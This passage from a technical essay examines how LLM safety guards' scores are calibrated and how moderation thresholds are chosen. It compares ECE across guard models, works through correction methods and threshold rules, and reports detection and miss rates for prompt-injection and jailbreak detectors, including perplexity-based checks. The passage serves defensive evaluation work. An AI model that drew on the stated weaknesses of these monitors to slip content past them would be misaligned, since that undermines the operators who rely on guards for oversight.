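Newer guards have not solved the problem. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured 13 guards on seven datasets, among them Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard from 2025 and their own LLaDA-Guard. Some of their results:

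| Guard | Average ECE | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 11.8% | 0.35 |
| NemoGuard | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.8% | 0.48 |

Llama Guard 4 is less well calibrated than its predecessor. Its ECE looks ordinary, but its NLL is higher than 0.69 (ln 2), the value a guard would get by scoring every item 0.5. The NLL is this high because Llama Guard 4 gives the correct label a tiny probability in some of its mistakes.

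LLaDA-Guard has the best calibration figures, though its own developers measured them. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, then compares the two, rather than predicting a label from the text. Lek and colleagues argue that having to account for every word makes a guard less likely to give a near-certain score because of a single alarming phrase.

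Two of the guards and several of the datasets also appear in Liu and colleagues' study, so we can compare the results directly. All figures are ECE:

| Dataset | WildGuard, Liu | WildGuard, Lek | Llama Guard 3, Liu | Llama Guard 3, Lek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set | 33.8% | 20.6% | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| XSTest | 5.0% | 3.3% | 13.9% | 7.7% |
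| BeaverTails | 23.2% | 12.7% | 32.3% | 26.6% |

The second study's figures are lower in every row, often by half. Liu and colleagues sampled 2,000 items from BeaverTails and shortened a few long OpenAI prompts, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not the gap on XSTest, which is a small fixed set of prompts. Details such as the bins and the prompt template evidently matter a great deal, so an ECE from one paper can't be compared with an ECE from another, even if the guard and the dataset have the same names.

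Changing how a guard is trained can improve its calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to respond consistently to texts with the same meaning, which cut the ECE of Llama Guard models on BeaverTails by 35 to 40%. The average ECE across all the guards in the study was still 28.7% after this training. Most operators can't retrain a guard, so they have to correct its scores instead.

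### Fitting a correction to labelled data

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. Let z be the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe", so that the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Temperature scaling divides z by a positive number T, the temperature:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. To find T, software tries different values on the labelled data and keeps the one with the lowest NLL.

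Suppose z is 4, which gives a score of 0.982. With a temperature of 4, z/T is 1 and the score becomes 0.731. Every item's z is divided by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Items also stay on the same side of 0.5, so a guard with that threshold returns the same verdicts. A guard with a threshold of 0.9, however, would now pass this item, which it used to flag. Its threshold has to drop to about 0.63 to flag the same items as before.

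Temperature scaling therefore can't fix a guard that flags too many harmless prompts. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) applied it to two detectors of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an LLM). Scaling roughly halved their ECE, but at a threshold of 0.5, their false-positive rates on deliberately difficult harmless prompts stayed at 38.3% and 47.0%.

Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per guard on the 450 prompts of XSTest and used it for every dataset. For responses, this lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guards, usually by one to three percentage points. The average ECE of MD-Judge, the best calibrated guard, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The gains for prompts were also small, and the prompt averages include XSTest itself.

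A small sample from the same source as the test data helped much more than a larger set from elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on 100 items from WildGuardMix's training data, Llama Guard's ECE on that dataset's test prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%. The temperature fitted on XSTest lowered it only to 26.0%. On responses, Llama Guard 3's ECE rose from 11.1% to 13.0% with the XSTest temperature but fell to 8.6% with the WildGuardMix one. Most teams can label a hundred items, though an ECE of 19.9% is still high.

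A single temperature can't fix a guard that leans towards one verdict. If z is 0, the score is 0.5 at any temperature, even if 80% of such items turn out to be unsafe. Platt scaling adds a second number to deal with this:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × z + b)))

The operator fits a and b together, again by minimising the NLL. Temperature scaling is the special case where b is 0 and a is 1/T. As long as a is positive, the ranking of items stays the same, but verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 can now change. With a = 0.25 and b = −1, the score of an item with z = 2 falls from 0.88 to 0.38. Fitting two parameters takes somewhat more data than fitting one, and the sample should contain plenty of both classes.

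Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower corrected one. It fits a staircase to the data, and each step's height is the share of unsafe items on it. Take six items in order of score:

| Raw score | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | safe | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Corrected score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

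The items at 0.60 and 0.70 are in the wrong order, so the method merges them into one step with a height of 0.5. The staircase can correct distortions of almost any shape, including ones that Platt scaling can't. But items on the same step become tied, which loses some of the ranking, and *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns that the method may overfit small samples.

The ends of the staircase are more dangerous for a guard. Two safe items at the bottom were enough to give every future item scoring below 0.40 a probability of exactly zero of being unsafe. *Beyond ECE* (2026) compared the methods on 15 tabular datasets, using its own measure of risky confidence. The uncorrected scores were risky on 6 datasets, the Platt-scaled scores on 3 and the isotonic regression scores on 11. These were not guard data, but any classifier with few labelled items at the extremes can have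 the same problem.

### Correcting a lean without labels

Contextual calibration corrects a guard's bias toward one label without needing labelled data. The operator gives the guard an input with no content, such as "N/A" or a single space, and records the probability of each label. An unbiased guard would presumably put both near 50%. When Liu and colleagues used a single space, the probability of "safe" was 90.5% for Llama Guard 3, 99.5% for WildGuard and 29.4% for Aegis-Guard-Defensive. To correct the score for a real input, the operator divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

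Suppose Llama Guard 3 scores a prompt 0.30:

"unsafe": 0.30 / 0.095 = 3.16
"safe": 0.70 / 0.905 = 0.77
corrected score = 3.16 / (3.16 + 0.77) ≈ 0.80

At a threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes from "safe" to "unsafe". Every item that originally scored above 0.095 now scores above 0.5. Contextual calibration doesn't change the ranking, and it has the same effect on verdicts as moving the threshold from 0.5 to the guard's score for an empty input, which is 0.095 here.

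Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. For prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. For responses, contextual calibration often made calibration worse, as with MD-Judge, whose ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

The recommendation to use contextual calibration for prompts is weaker than it looks, because two of the seven prompt datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, contain only unsafe items. A correction that raises scores is almost certain to look good on them. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on these two sets, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, where most prompts are safe. On average across the five datasets that contain both safe and unsafe prompts, contextual calibration improves only two of the six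 guards, the first Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard-Defensive. It is slightly worse than no correction for Aegis-Guard-Permissive and Llama Guard 3, and clearly worse for WildGuard.

An empty input is a quick way to test whether a classifier leans toward "safe" or "unsafe", and *UniGuard* (2026) describes it as useful for this. Labeling some items and fitting Platt scaling to them is a better way to correct the lean.

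| Method | Data needed | Ranking | Verdicts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | labelled items; 100 helped in Liu and colleagues' test | unchanged | unchanged |
| Platt scaling | labelled items of both classes | unchanged if a is positive | can change |
| Isotonic regression | many labelled items over the whole range of scores | can gain ties | can change |
| Contextual calibration | one empty input | unchanged | can change |

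All four need a score, not just a verdict. Reasoning guards' scores cluster near 0 and 1, where they do little to distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

### Correcting for prevalence

Calibration on a benchmark doesn't carry over to traffic with a lower prevalence of unsafe prompts, just as precision doesn't. Suppose a test set has 10,000 unsafe and 10,000 safe prompts, and 900 of the unsafe and 100 of the safe ones score about 0.90. The score is calibrated at that level, since 900 of those 1,000 prompts are unsafe. Now suppose the guard runs on a service that receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 (1%) are unsafe. If 9% of the unsafe prompts and 1% of the safe ones again score about 0.90, that group contains 90 unsafe and 990 safe prompts, so only 8.3% of it is unsafe.

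Bayes' rule gives the same result without counting. It is easiest in odds, the probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "safe":

new odds = old odds × (odds of "unsafe" in the traffic / odds of "unsafe" in the test set)

The old odds are 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. The odds of "unsafe" are 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.0101 in the traffic and 1 in the test set, so the new odds are 9 × 0.0101 ≈ 0.091. Dividing the new odds by 1 plus the new odds gives the new probability, 0.091 / 1.091 ≈ 0.083.

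The correction adds the same constant to every item's z, here ln(0.01 / 0.99), or about −4.6, so the ranking stays the same. The constant plays the same role as b in Platt scaling, but it is calculated from the two prevalences instead of fitted. After the correction, an item is more likely unsafe than safe only if its original score was above 0.99.

An operator needs to know the prevalence of unsafe prompts in the traffic, but Lek and colleagues note that it is often unknown. Their own guard assumes that the two classes are equally common. The corrected probability is sensitive to the prevalence estimate. If 2% of the traffic is unsafe instead of 1%, the prompt with an original score of 0.90 has a 15.5% chance of being unsafe, nearly double its chance at 1%.

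The correction also assumes that unsafe prompts have the same spread of scores in the traffic as in the test set, and that safe prompts do too. Benchmarks often break this assumption. XSTest's safe prompts are written to resemble unsafe ones, so they probably score higher than ordinary safe traffic. Attackers on a live service may also write better-disguised prompts than those in a benchmark. A labelled sample of the traffic avoids the problem, but if 1% of prompts are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten unsafe ones.

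### Whose labels the score matches

People disagree about what is unsafe, although the discussion so far has assumed that each item has one correct label. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had several LLMs label items from BeaverTails, and each pair disagreed on 10 to 20% of the items. Human annotators would probably disagree more than the LLMs did, as earlier studies found on such tasks.

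Dataset labels usually come from a majority vote among annotators, which distorts ECE. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a prompt unsafe. A guard score of 0.60 matches that split exactly. But the majority label is "unsafe", so the guard's verdict counts as fully correct with a confidence of only 0.60, a gap of 0.40. If many prompts are like this, the guard appears badly underconfident, and the only way to lower its ECE is to make its scores more extreme than the split among annotators.

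Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hypothetical classifier that reproduced the vote shares exactly had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a real language model, looked better with an ECE of 0.14, although its prediction differed from the majority vote on a quarter of the items. Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. ChaosNLI consists of items chosen because annotators disagreed about them, so the effect would be smaller on an ordinary moderation set. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying, raises the same objection in content moderation.

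Baan and colleagues suggest comparing the scores with the vote shares item by item, which takes many votes per item. Another remedy needs fewer votes per item: keep the individual votes and compute ECE against them instead of the majority label. In the example, the guard's "unsafe" verdict then counts as correct for 60 votes and wrong for 40, and the gap disappears.

Individual votes don't help when the annotators followed different rules. To pool their datasets, Lek and colleagues counted an item as unsafe if its original label was harmful, toxic or in violation of a policy. A guard trained on one policy will look miscalibrated on data labelled under another, even if it applies its own policy perfectly. This may be partly why WildGuard's ECE was so much higher on OpenAI's moderation set than on XSTest. Liu and colleagues left ShieldGemma out of their study because it judges one policy at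 a time, so the public datasets were a poor match for it.

*ProbGuard* (2026) calibrates a guard's score to an estimated risk instead of human labels. It derives the estimate from the first words of an LLM's response and their probabilities. Disagreement among annotators therefore doesn't affect the target, but any errors in the estimate do.

The question about the locked door scored 0.38. Reviewers for a locksmiths' forum might label hardly any such questions unsafe, while reviewers for a teenagers' service might label half of them unsafe, so no single correction can turn 0.38 into the right probability for both. Each operator has to fit and check its own correction on labels that its reviewers assign under its policy, and repeat this whenever the policy or the model changes.

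## How thresholds are usually set, and what goes wrong

Researchers and product teams usually pick a threshold using one of a few common rules. Each rule relies on an assumption about the scores, the traffic or how much harm mistakes do, and the operator usually notices that the assumption is wrong only after counting errors at the chosen threshold.

### The likelier token, or 0.5

A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest wrong verdicts if the scores are calibrated for the traffic. It is the right choice if missing an unsafe item is also as bad as flagging a safe one. Operators seldom check either condition. The two errors may not be equally bad, and either could be worse. A missed request for a weapon can do great harm, while *TWGuard* reports from field use that false positives spoil the user experience and raise maintenance costs.

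Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, call 0.5 common practice and tested it on a benchmark they had built for Southeast Asia. The benchmark has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English, Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. It has three parts:

- The general part takes 600 prompts and responses from three English safety datasets. Annotators corrected machine translations of them.
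- For the "in-the-wild" part, native speakers wrote pairs of prompts, one safe and one harmful, about the same local topic.
- The content-generation part asks for texts that encourage things people should not do in a given country. Four annotators labelled each item, and items without a clear majority became "sensitive". Sensitive prompts count as safe in the evaluation, and sensitive responses as harmful.

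The researchers then varied the threshold for three models. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Gemma 3 27B, a general model that they prompted with a list of harm categories, flagged too much at every threshold, and its results hardly changed with the threshold. The threshold has little effect when nearly all of a model's scores are close to 0 or 1, because moving it between those extremes changes few verdicts.

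Their results for the 600 general prompts in English, presumably at a threshold of 0.5, show how different the three models are. The recall column can be calculated from the other figures, since 349 of the prompts are harmful.

| Guard | AUPRC | F1 | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0% | 68.6% | 13.5% | 57% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9% | 84.1% | 12.0% | 79% |
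| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3% | 84.6% | 44.2% | 97% |
| Flagging everything | – | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |

ShieldGemma 9B has a lower F1 than a rule that flags every prompt, although it ranks the prompts fairly well. The 2-billion-parameter version did far worse in Burmese, catching about 15 of the 349 harmful prompts and wrongly flagging one of the 251 safe ones. Its AUPRC was 74.0%, compared with about 58% for a random order, so its scores carried information that the threshold discarded.

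The 0.1 threshold is better by F1, but F1 has a built-in weighting of missed harmful prompts against wrongly flagged safe ones, and an operator may weigh them differently. Llama Guard 3 and Gemma 3 have almost the same F1 in the table, yet few operators would be indifferent between them, because Llama Guard 3 missed about 74 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 30 safe ones, while Gemma 3 missed 12 and wrongly flagged 111.

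### The highest F1

Many teams try a range of thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the highest F1. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that this doesn't require calibrated scores, only scores that rank items correctly. Choosing a threshold this way commits the operator to a particular trade-off, though it looks neutral because F1 combines precision and recall. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) worked out that trade-off in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

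F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × caught / (flagged + unsafe)

where "caught" is the number of unsafe items that the guard flags, "flagged" is the number of all items it flags and "unsafe" is the number of all unsafe items. Now let the guard flag one more item, with a calibrated score of s. The denominator grows by 1 and the numerator grows by 2s on average. F1 rises only if 2s is greater than the present F1, that is, if s is greater than half of it. The best threshold is therefore half the best attainable F1. If the best F1 is 0.80, the threshold is 0.40, and since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5.

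The threshold also fixes how many wrong flags the operator accepts for each catch. At 0.40, borderline items are 40% unsafe, so the guard makes three wrong flags for every two catches among them. With a best F1 of 0.20, the threshold drops to 0.10, and the guard makes nine wrong flags per catch among borderline items. The F1 rule allows more wrong flags per catch when the guard is worse or unsafe items are rarer, even though nobody has decided that it should. Lipton and colleagues point out that a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is stays constant regardless of how well the classifier performs.

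Tuning a threshold for F1 makes the decision on each item depend on the other scores in its batch. An item with a score of 0.10 gets flagged if that is the highest score there. In a large batch where every other item scores 0.50, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same item passes. A classifier that gives every item the same score gets its highest F1 by flagging everything, however rare the unsafe items are. Lipton and colleagues studied a system that tags biomedical articles with 26,853 subject labels. If it loses the features that identify the rare labels, tuning for F1 makes it apply those labels often. A guard with a separately tuned threshold for each category of harm could flag almost everything in a category it can't recognise.

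The best F1 threshold also moves with the prevalence of the test set. Here is one guard with invented error rates, measured on test sets that differ only in their share of unsafe items:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | F1, 5% unsafe | F1, 50% unsafe | F1, 80% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 2% | **0.61** | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 10% | 0.45 | **0.87** | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 35% | 0.22 | 0.83 | **0.93** |
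| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

A team that tunes on the third test set picks a threshold of 0.2. On traffic with 5% unsafe prompts, that threshold wrongly flags 35% of the safe prompts and gives about a third of the F1 that 0.8 would.

Lipton's result also helps to interpret the peak near 0.1 in SEA-SafeguardBench. A threshold of 0 flags everything, so the best F1 is at least the F1 of flagging everything. For prompts, that is 0.74 on the general part, 0.67 on the in-the-wild part and 0.36 on the content-generation part, where only 22% of the prompts count as harmful. If the scores were calibrated, the best threshold would be at least half of those values, or 0.37, 0.33 and 0.18. A peak near 0.1 therefore suggests that both guards' scores are too low on this data, and the evidence is clear if the curves cover the general or in-the-wild part. The empty-input test also suggested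 this for Llama Guard 3, whose neutral point was 0.095.

So an F1 measured at 0.5 understates how well these two guards can separate harmful from harmless prompts. But an operator shouldn't just copy the 0.1 threshold, because harmful prompts are probably much rarer on a live service than in the benchmark, and that raises the threshold that gives the best F1. Tasawong and colleagues also found the best threshold on the same data they used to measure F1, so they did not test whether it holds on new prompts.

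### Choosing the threshold on the test data

Since the threshold that gives the best F1 differs between datasets, some researchers choose a new one for each. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) describes a guard that needs no training. For each prompt, the guard calculates how the protected model's parameters would have to change to make the answer "Sure" more likely, and compares that change with the one for known unsafe prompts. It does the same for "Sorry", and flags the prompt only if both similarities exceed their thresholds.

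Both thresholds are the points of highest F1. In their method section, Chiniya and colleagues write that they chose them using 20 template prompts, ten safe and ten unsafe. But the threshold curves in the paper come from ToxicChat and XSTest, two of the three benchmarks they then use to score the guard. On ToxicChat, the best threshold is near 0.25 for "Sure" and near 0.40 for "Sorry". On XSTest, "Sorry" keeps a good balance at thresholds up to 0.50. The researchers present this "flexible per-dataset calibration" as a strength.

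A live guard doesn't have this flexibility, because its prompts don't come labelled by dataset. The share of harmful prompts also varies widely across the three benchmarks, from 7% in ToxicChat to 44% in XSTest and 100% in AdvBench. Because AdvBench has no safe prompts, a guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 100% on it, and any guard would get the reported false-positive rate of zero.

Tuning thresholds on the test data also inflates the reported score. The threshold with the highest F1 among many candidates ranks first partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new data. If the thresholds were chosen from the benchmark curves, the guard's F1 scores of 91.7% on XSTest and 69.9% on ToxicChat are best cases. A drop in F1 on new prompts at the same thresholds would be a sign of this problem.

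Researchers can avoid this with little extra work. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard that lets a request proceed, asks a person or refuses. Its developers plotted the results for every threshold on the test set, but also ran a separate check with a threshold chosen on validation data. The new threshold was slightly lower, and the main conclusions held. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security guard, uses a single published threshold for all datasets. The developers chose it using predictions for items that the model had not trained on, taking the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. They then calculated the threshold that would give the same false-positive rate on each data source alone. If these thresholds vary widely, readers can see that the single threshold suits some sources badly.

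### Recall minus false-positive rate

Another rule is to choose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. Unlike the best F1 threshold, this threshold doesn't change with prevalence, because neither rate depends on prevalence. In the invented table above, the index is highest at a threshold of 0.5 for all three test sets, where it is 75 points.

That stability comes from giving one point of recall the same weight as one point of the false-positive rate. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, each point is the same number of items. On a service where 1% of 10,000 prompts are unsafe, a point of recall is one unsafe prompt and a point of the false-positive rate is 99 safe ones. Under the rule, catching one more unsafe prompt would justify wrongly flagging up to 99 safe ones.

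In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied the Youden rule to three classifiers they had trained from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B on a publicly available safety dataset. They chose the thresholds using 100 harmful and 100 benign items from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and benign statements about social groups. They set a second, "pessimistic" threshold at the lowest score among the 100 harmful items. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

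| Classifier | Youden threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Lowest-score threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 6% | 0.13 | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 25% | 0.15 | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 3% | 0.80 | 100% | 3% |

At the Youden threshold, which Kezins and colleagues call the optimal decision boundary, precision is only 13% for BERT and 3% for GPT-2 if 1% of prompts are unsafe. An operator would get a review queue of mostly harmless prompts, even though the Youden index looked good on the test set.

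### The lowest score among known harmful items

The pessimistic threshold appeals to people who want no misses, but it will catch every future harmful item only if the sample already contains one about as hard to detect as any that will come. Kezins and colleagues describe it as a zero-miss guarantee on the observed dataset, and their larger sample shows that the guarantee does not hold beyond that dataset. Among 10,000 known harmful items, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B, all below the thresholds that had given perfect recall on 100 items.

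Some misses were to be expected. If 100 harmful items are a random sample, the next harmful item has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below all of them, so 10,000 such items should produce about a hundred misses. As the sample grows, its lowest score can fall but not rise, so the threshold tends to drop and more benign items get flagged. GPT-2's threshold would be 0.002 if it were set on all 10,000 items, and GPT-2 already flagged 83% of the benign items at 0.15. A single benign item mislabelled as harmful can also pull the threshold down.

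The study's main method doesn't fix the rule's weakness. Kezins and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to BERT's internal representations of the harmful items and calculated the share that would score above each threshold. The share was 55% at 0.48 and 100% at 0.13. The 100% describes the fitted curve and doesn't guarantee that every harmful item will score above 0.13, since one known harmful item scored 0.070. The researchers tested only their own toxicity classifiers, so the figures don't apply to commercial guards, but the rule has the same weakness when used with those guards.

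NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, describes a check that uses a milder version of this rule to catch attacks that attach strings of gibberish to a prompt. The check measures perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. The default threshold, 1845.65, is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 known attacks, so it catches 49 of them. It also flags 0.04% of ordinary prompts. The rule works here because gibberish is so unlike normal English, but NVIDIA warns of far more false positives on other languages and on code.

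A second check in the same software divides a prompt's length by its perplexity. Its default threshold is instead an average: 89.79, the mean of that ratio over a set of known jailbreaks. A few very high values pull the mean far above the median of 47.32, so the check catches only 31% of the jailbreaks while flagging 7.4% of the other prompts. NVIDIA publishes the error rates alongside both defaults, so an operator can at least see how each threshold performs.

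### A sensitivity setting

Other products leave the threshold to the customer. OpenGuardrails has three presets, low (0.3), medium (0.5) and high (0.7), but Wang and Li don't give a false-positive rate or recall for any of them. They expect administrators to choose according to their tolerance for risk, which assumes that administrators can tell which preset matches it.

Sensitivity labels such as "high" are ambiguous. Wang and Li explain that a higher sensitivity acts on "unsafe" signals with lower confidence, and so flags more. But their formula sets the threshold to 0.7 for "high", which produces the fewest flags. An administrator of a children's service who picks "high" for more protection could therefore get less. Only a test with labelled prompts would show the mistake, because it can't be seen from the setting's name or value.

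The jailbreak check in OpenAI's guardrails software also requires a minimum confidence, which the documentation's sample configuration sets to 0.7. Developers often keep the values in sample code, but 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing for every guard. In Kezins and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B caught all 100 harmful items at a threshold of 0.80, while BERT missed 14 at 0.48.

A freely adjustable threshold is still better than a hidden one. Wang and Li's software lets each request set its own threshold between 0 and 1, so a bank and a fiction-writing site can use the same guard with different thresholds. But the customer lacks a table of error rates. The vendor could produce one using a public dataset, and the customer could then replace those figures with ones from their own traffic.

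### Error rates that don't match the threshold

Published error rates used to check a default threshold may be miscalculated. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined guards that judge an AI agent's actions by their similarity to known texts. For one classifier, the published false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 50%, but directly counting the flagged safe items gave 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%.

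When no item scored exactly 0.5, the public code estimated error rates at that threshold by linear interpolation between the nearest thresholds on either side, instead of counting verdicts. Those thresholds can be far apart if a classifier produces only a few different scores. On a finite dataset, error rates change in steps, only at scores that items have, so the interpolated values can be wrong. Counting verdicts directly changed the false-positive rate in 19 of 21 configurations. The AUROC did not change, because the interpolation did not affect how items were ranked.

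The false-positive rates in Gradient-Controlled Decoding have a different problem. Chiniya and colleagues define the rate as the share of benign queries that the guard blocks, and report 3.3% for XSTest. But their precision and recall imply 15 false positives, which is 3.3% of all 450 prompts and 6.0% of the 250 safe ones. The guard still has a lower rate than an earlier one, whose reported 7.1% should be 12.8%, but an operator relying on the 3.3% figure would expect only about half as many benign queries to be blocked as actually would be. Publishing the counts of true and false positives and negatives would let readers catch both kinds of error.

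### The case for defaults

A default threshold of 0.5 can still be a reasonable choice. It needs no labelled data, which a team may not have on the first day of a deployment. It is also reproducible, since two laboratories that run the same guard on the same prompts should get nearly the same verdicts, with no tuning procedure to describe or dispute. And because nobody fitted the threshold to the benchmark, the F1 isn't inflated by picking whichever threshold happened to score best there. If one developer tunes on the test set and the others keep 0.5, the comparison favours the one who tuned.

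A threshold set on a small labelled sample can also be unreliable. Kezins and colleagues set both of their thresholds using 100 harmful and 100 benign items, and the pessimistic one depends on a single score. A team that replaces the default of 0.5 with a value tuned on a few dozen prompts may be fitting noise in the sample.

These advantages justify using 0.5 as a starting point and as a common reference in benchmarks, provided that the benchmark also reports AUPRC or a full curve. Otherwise a guard whose scores run low, like ShieldGemma, looks much worse than it is. Once labels exist, these advantages don't justify leaving the threshold at 0.5. A few hundred labelled prompts from the service are enough for a rough estimate of the false-positive rate at that threshold. If the guard blocks 12% of harmless prompts, the operator has to decide whether that is acceptable, which neither F1 nor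 the Youden index can determine.

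## Deriving a threshold from costs or an error limit

An operator can choose a threshold based on the damage each kind of mistake does (its cost) or on a limit for one of the two error rates. Costs work well when the damage from separate mistakes adds up and someone can at least roughly compare a miss with a false alarm (a safe item that the guard flags). A limit works better when the operator has a fixed capacity, such as a review team with time for only 1,000 flags a day, or has made a promise, such as a contract that caps the share of harmless prompts the guard blocks.

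### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Let p be the probability that a prompt is unsafe, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the prompt is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of passing it is p × C_FN. The guard should flag when flagging costs no more than passing:

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN
C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN)
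p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form of this threshold, in which correct verdicts can also have costs. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091. The guard then flags many prompts that are probably safe. Elkan compares this to a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

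Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so an operator only has to choose that ratio. The costs don't have to be in money. Elkan also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. If the locked-door question's score of 0.38 is a calibrated probability, the guard should flag the question when a miss is at least 0.62 / 0.38, or about 1.6, times as bad as a false alarm.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For a guard, the cost of a miss is the extra harm done by passing an unsafe prompt instead of flagging it. Suppose a team sets the cost ratio at 10 because a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the LLM behind the guard would refuse nine in ten of the missed prompts anyway, the average miss is as bad as one false alarm, and the threshold should be 0.5 instead of 0.091. The team should measure that refusal rate on prompts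 the guard has missed, since the LLM may be less likely to refuse these than other unsafe prompts.

The ratio can also differ between items. In Elkan's credit card example, the loss from approving a fraudulent payment equals the amount of the payment. A guard that scores each category of harm separately can have a separate threshold for each. A ratio of 2 for insults gives a threshold of 1/3, and a ratio of 1,000 for weapons gives about 0.001.

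### Why the formula needs a calibrated score

Suppose a guard is overconfident and needs a temperature of 4 (temperature scaling divides the difference between the two logits by this number). If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the guard should flag a prompt when the corrected score is at least 1/11, or about 0.091. With z as the unsafe logit minus the safe logit, this threshold is at z/4 = −ln 10, so z is about −9.2 and the raw score is 1 / (1 + 10⁴), or about 0.0001. An operator who applies 0.091 to the raw score instead flags only prompts whose corrected probability of being unsafe is at least 0.36, which treats a miss as 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

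A change in prevalence can distort the threshold just as much. Suppose a guard's scores are calibrated on a benchmark where half the prompts are unsafe, but only 1% of prompts in live traffic are. After the odds correction for prevalence, a 1/11 probability that a live prompt is unsafe corresponds to a benchmark score of 0.908. Applying a threshold of 0.091 to the uncorrected score would flag live prompts whose probability of being unsafe is as low as 0.1%, as if a miss were 990 times as bad as a false alarm.

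An operator can choose a threshold without using probabilities by trying each one on labelled data and keeping the one with the lowest total cost, C_FP × false alarms + C_FN × misses. If the sample has a larger share of unsafe prompts than the traffic, the operator needs to reweight the counts to match. Elkan recommends finding the threshold empirically for naive Bayes classifiers, which usually rank items well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The method needs enough unsafe examples near the best threshold, and the operator should check the result on data not used to choose it.

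### Putting a price on a catastrophe

Many people object that nobody can estimate the cost of the worst misses. If one missed prompt in ten million helps someone make a biological weapon, estimates of the average cost of a miss will differ by orders of magnitude, and a threshold calculated from such an estimate may look more precise than it is.

But an operator who refuses to name a ratio still ends up with one. A threshold t on a calibrated probability implies that a miss is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm:

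| Threshold | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 999 |

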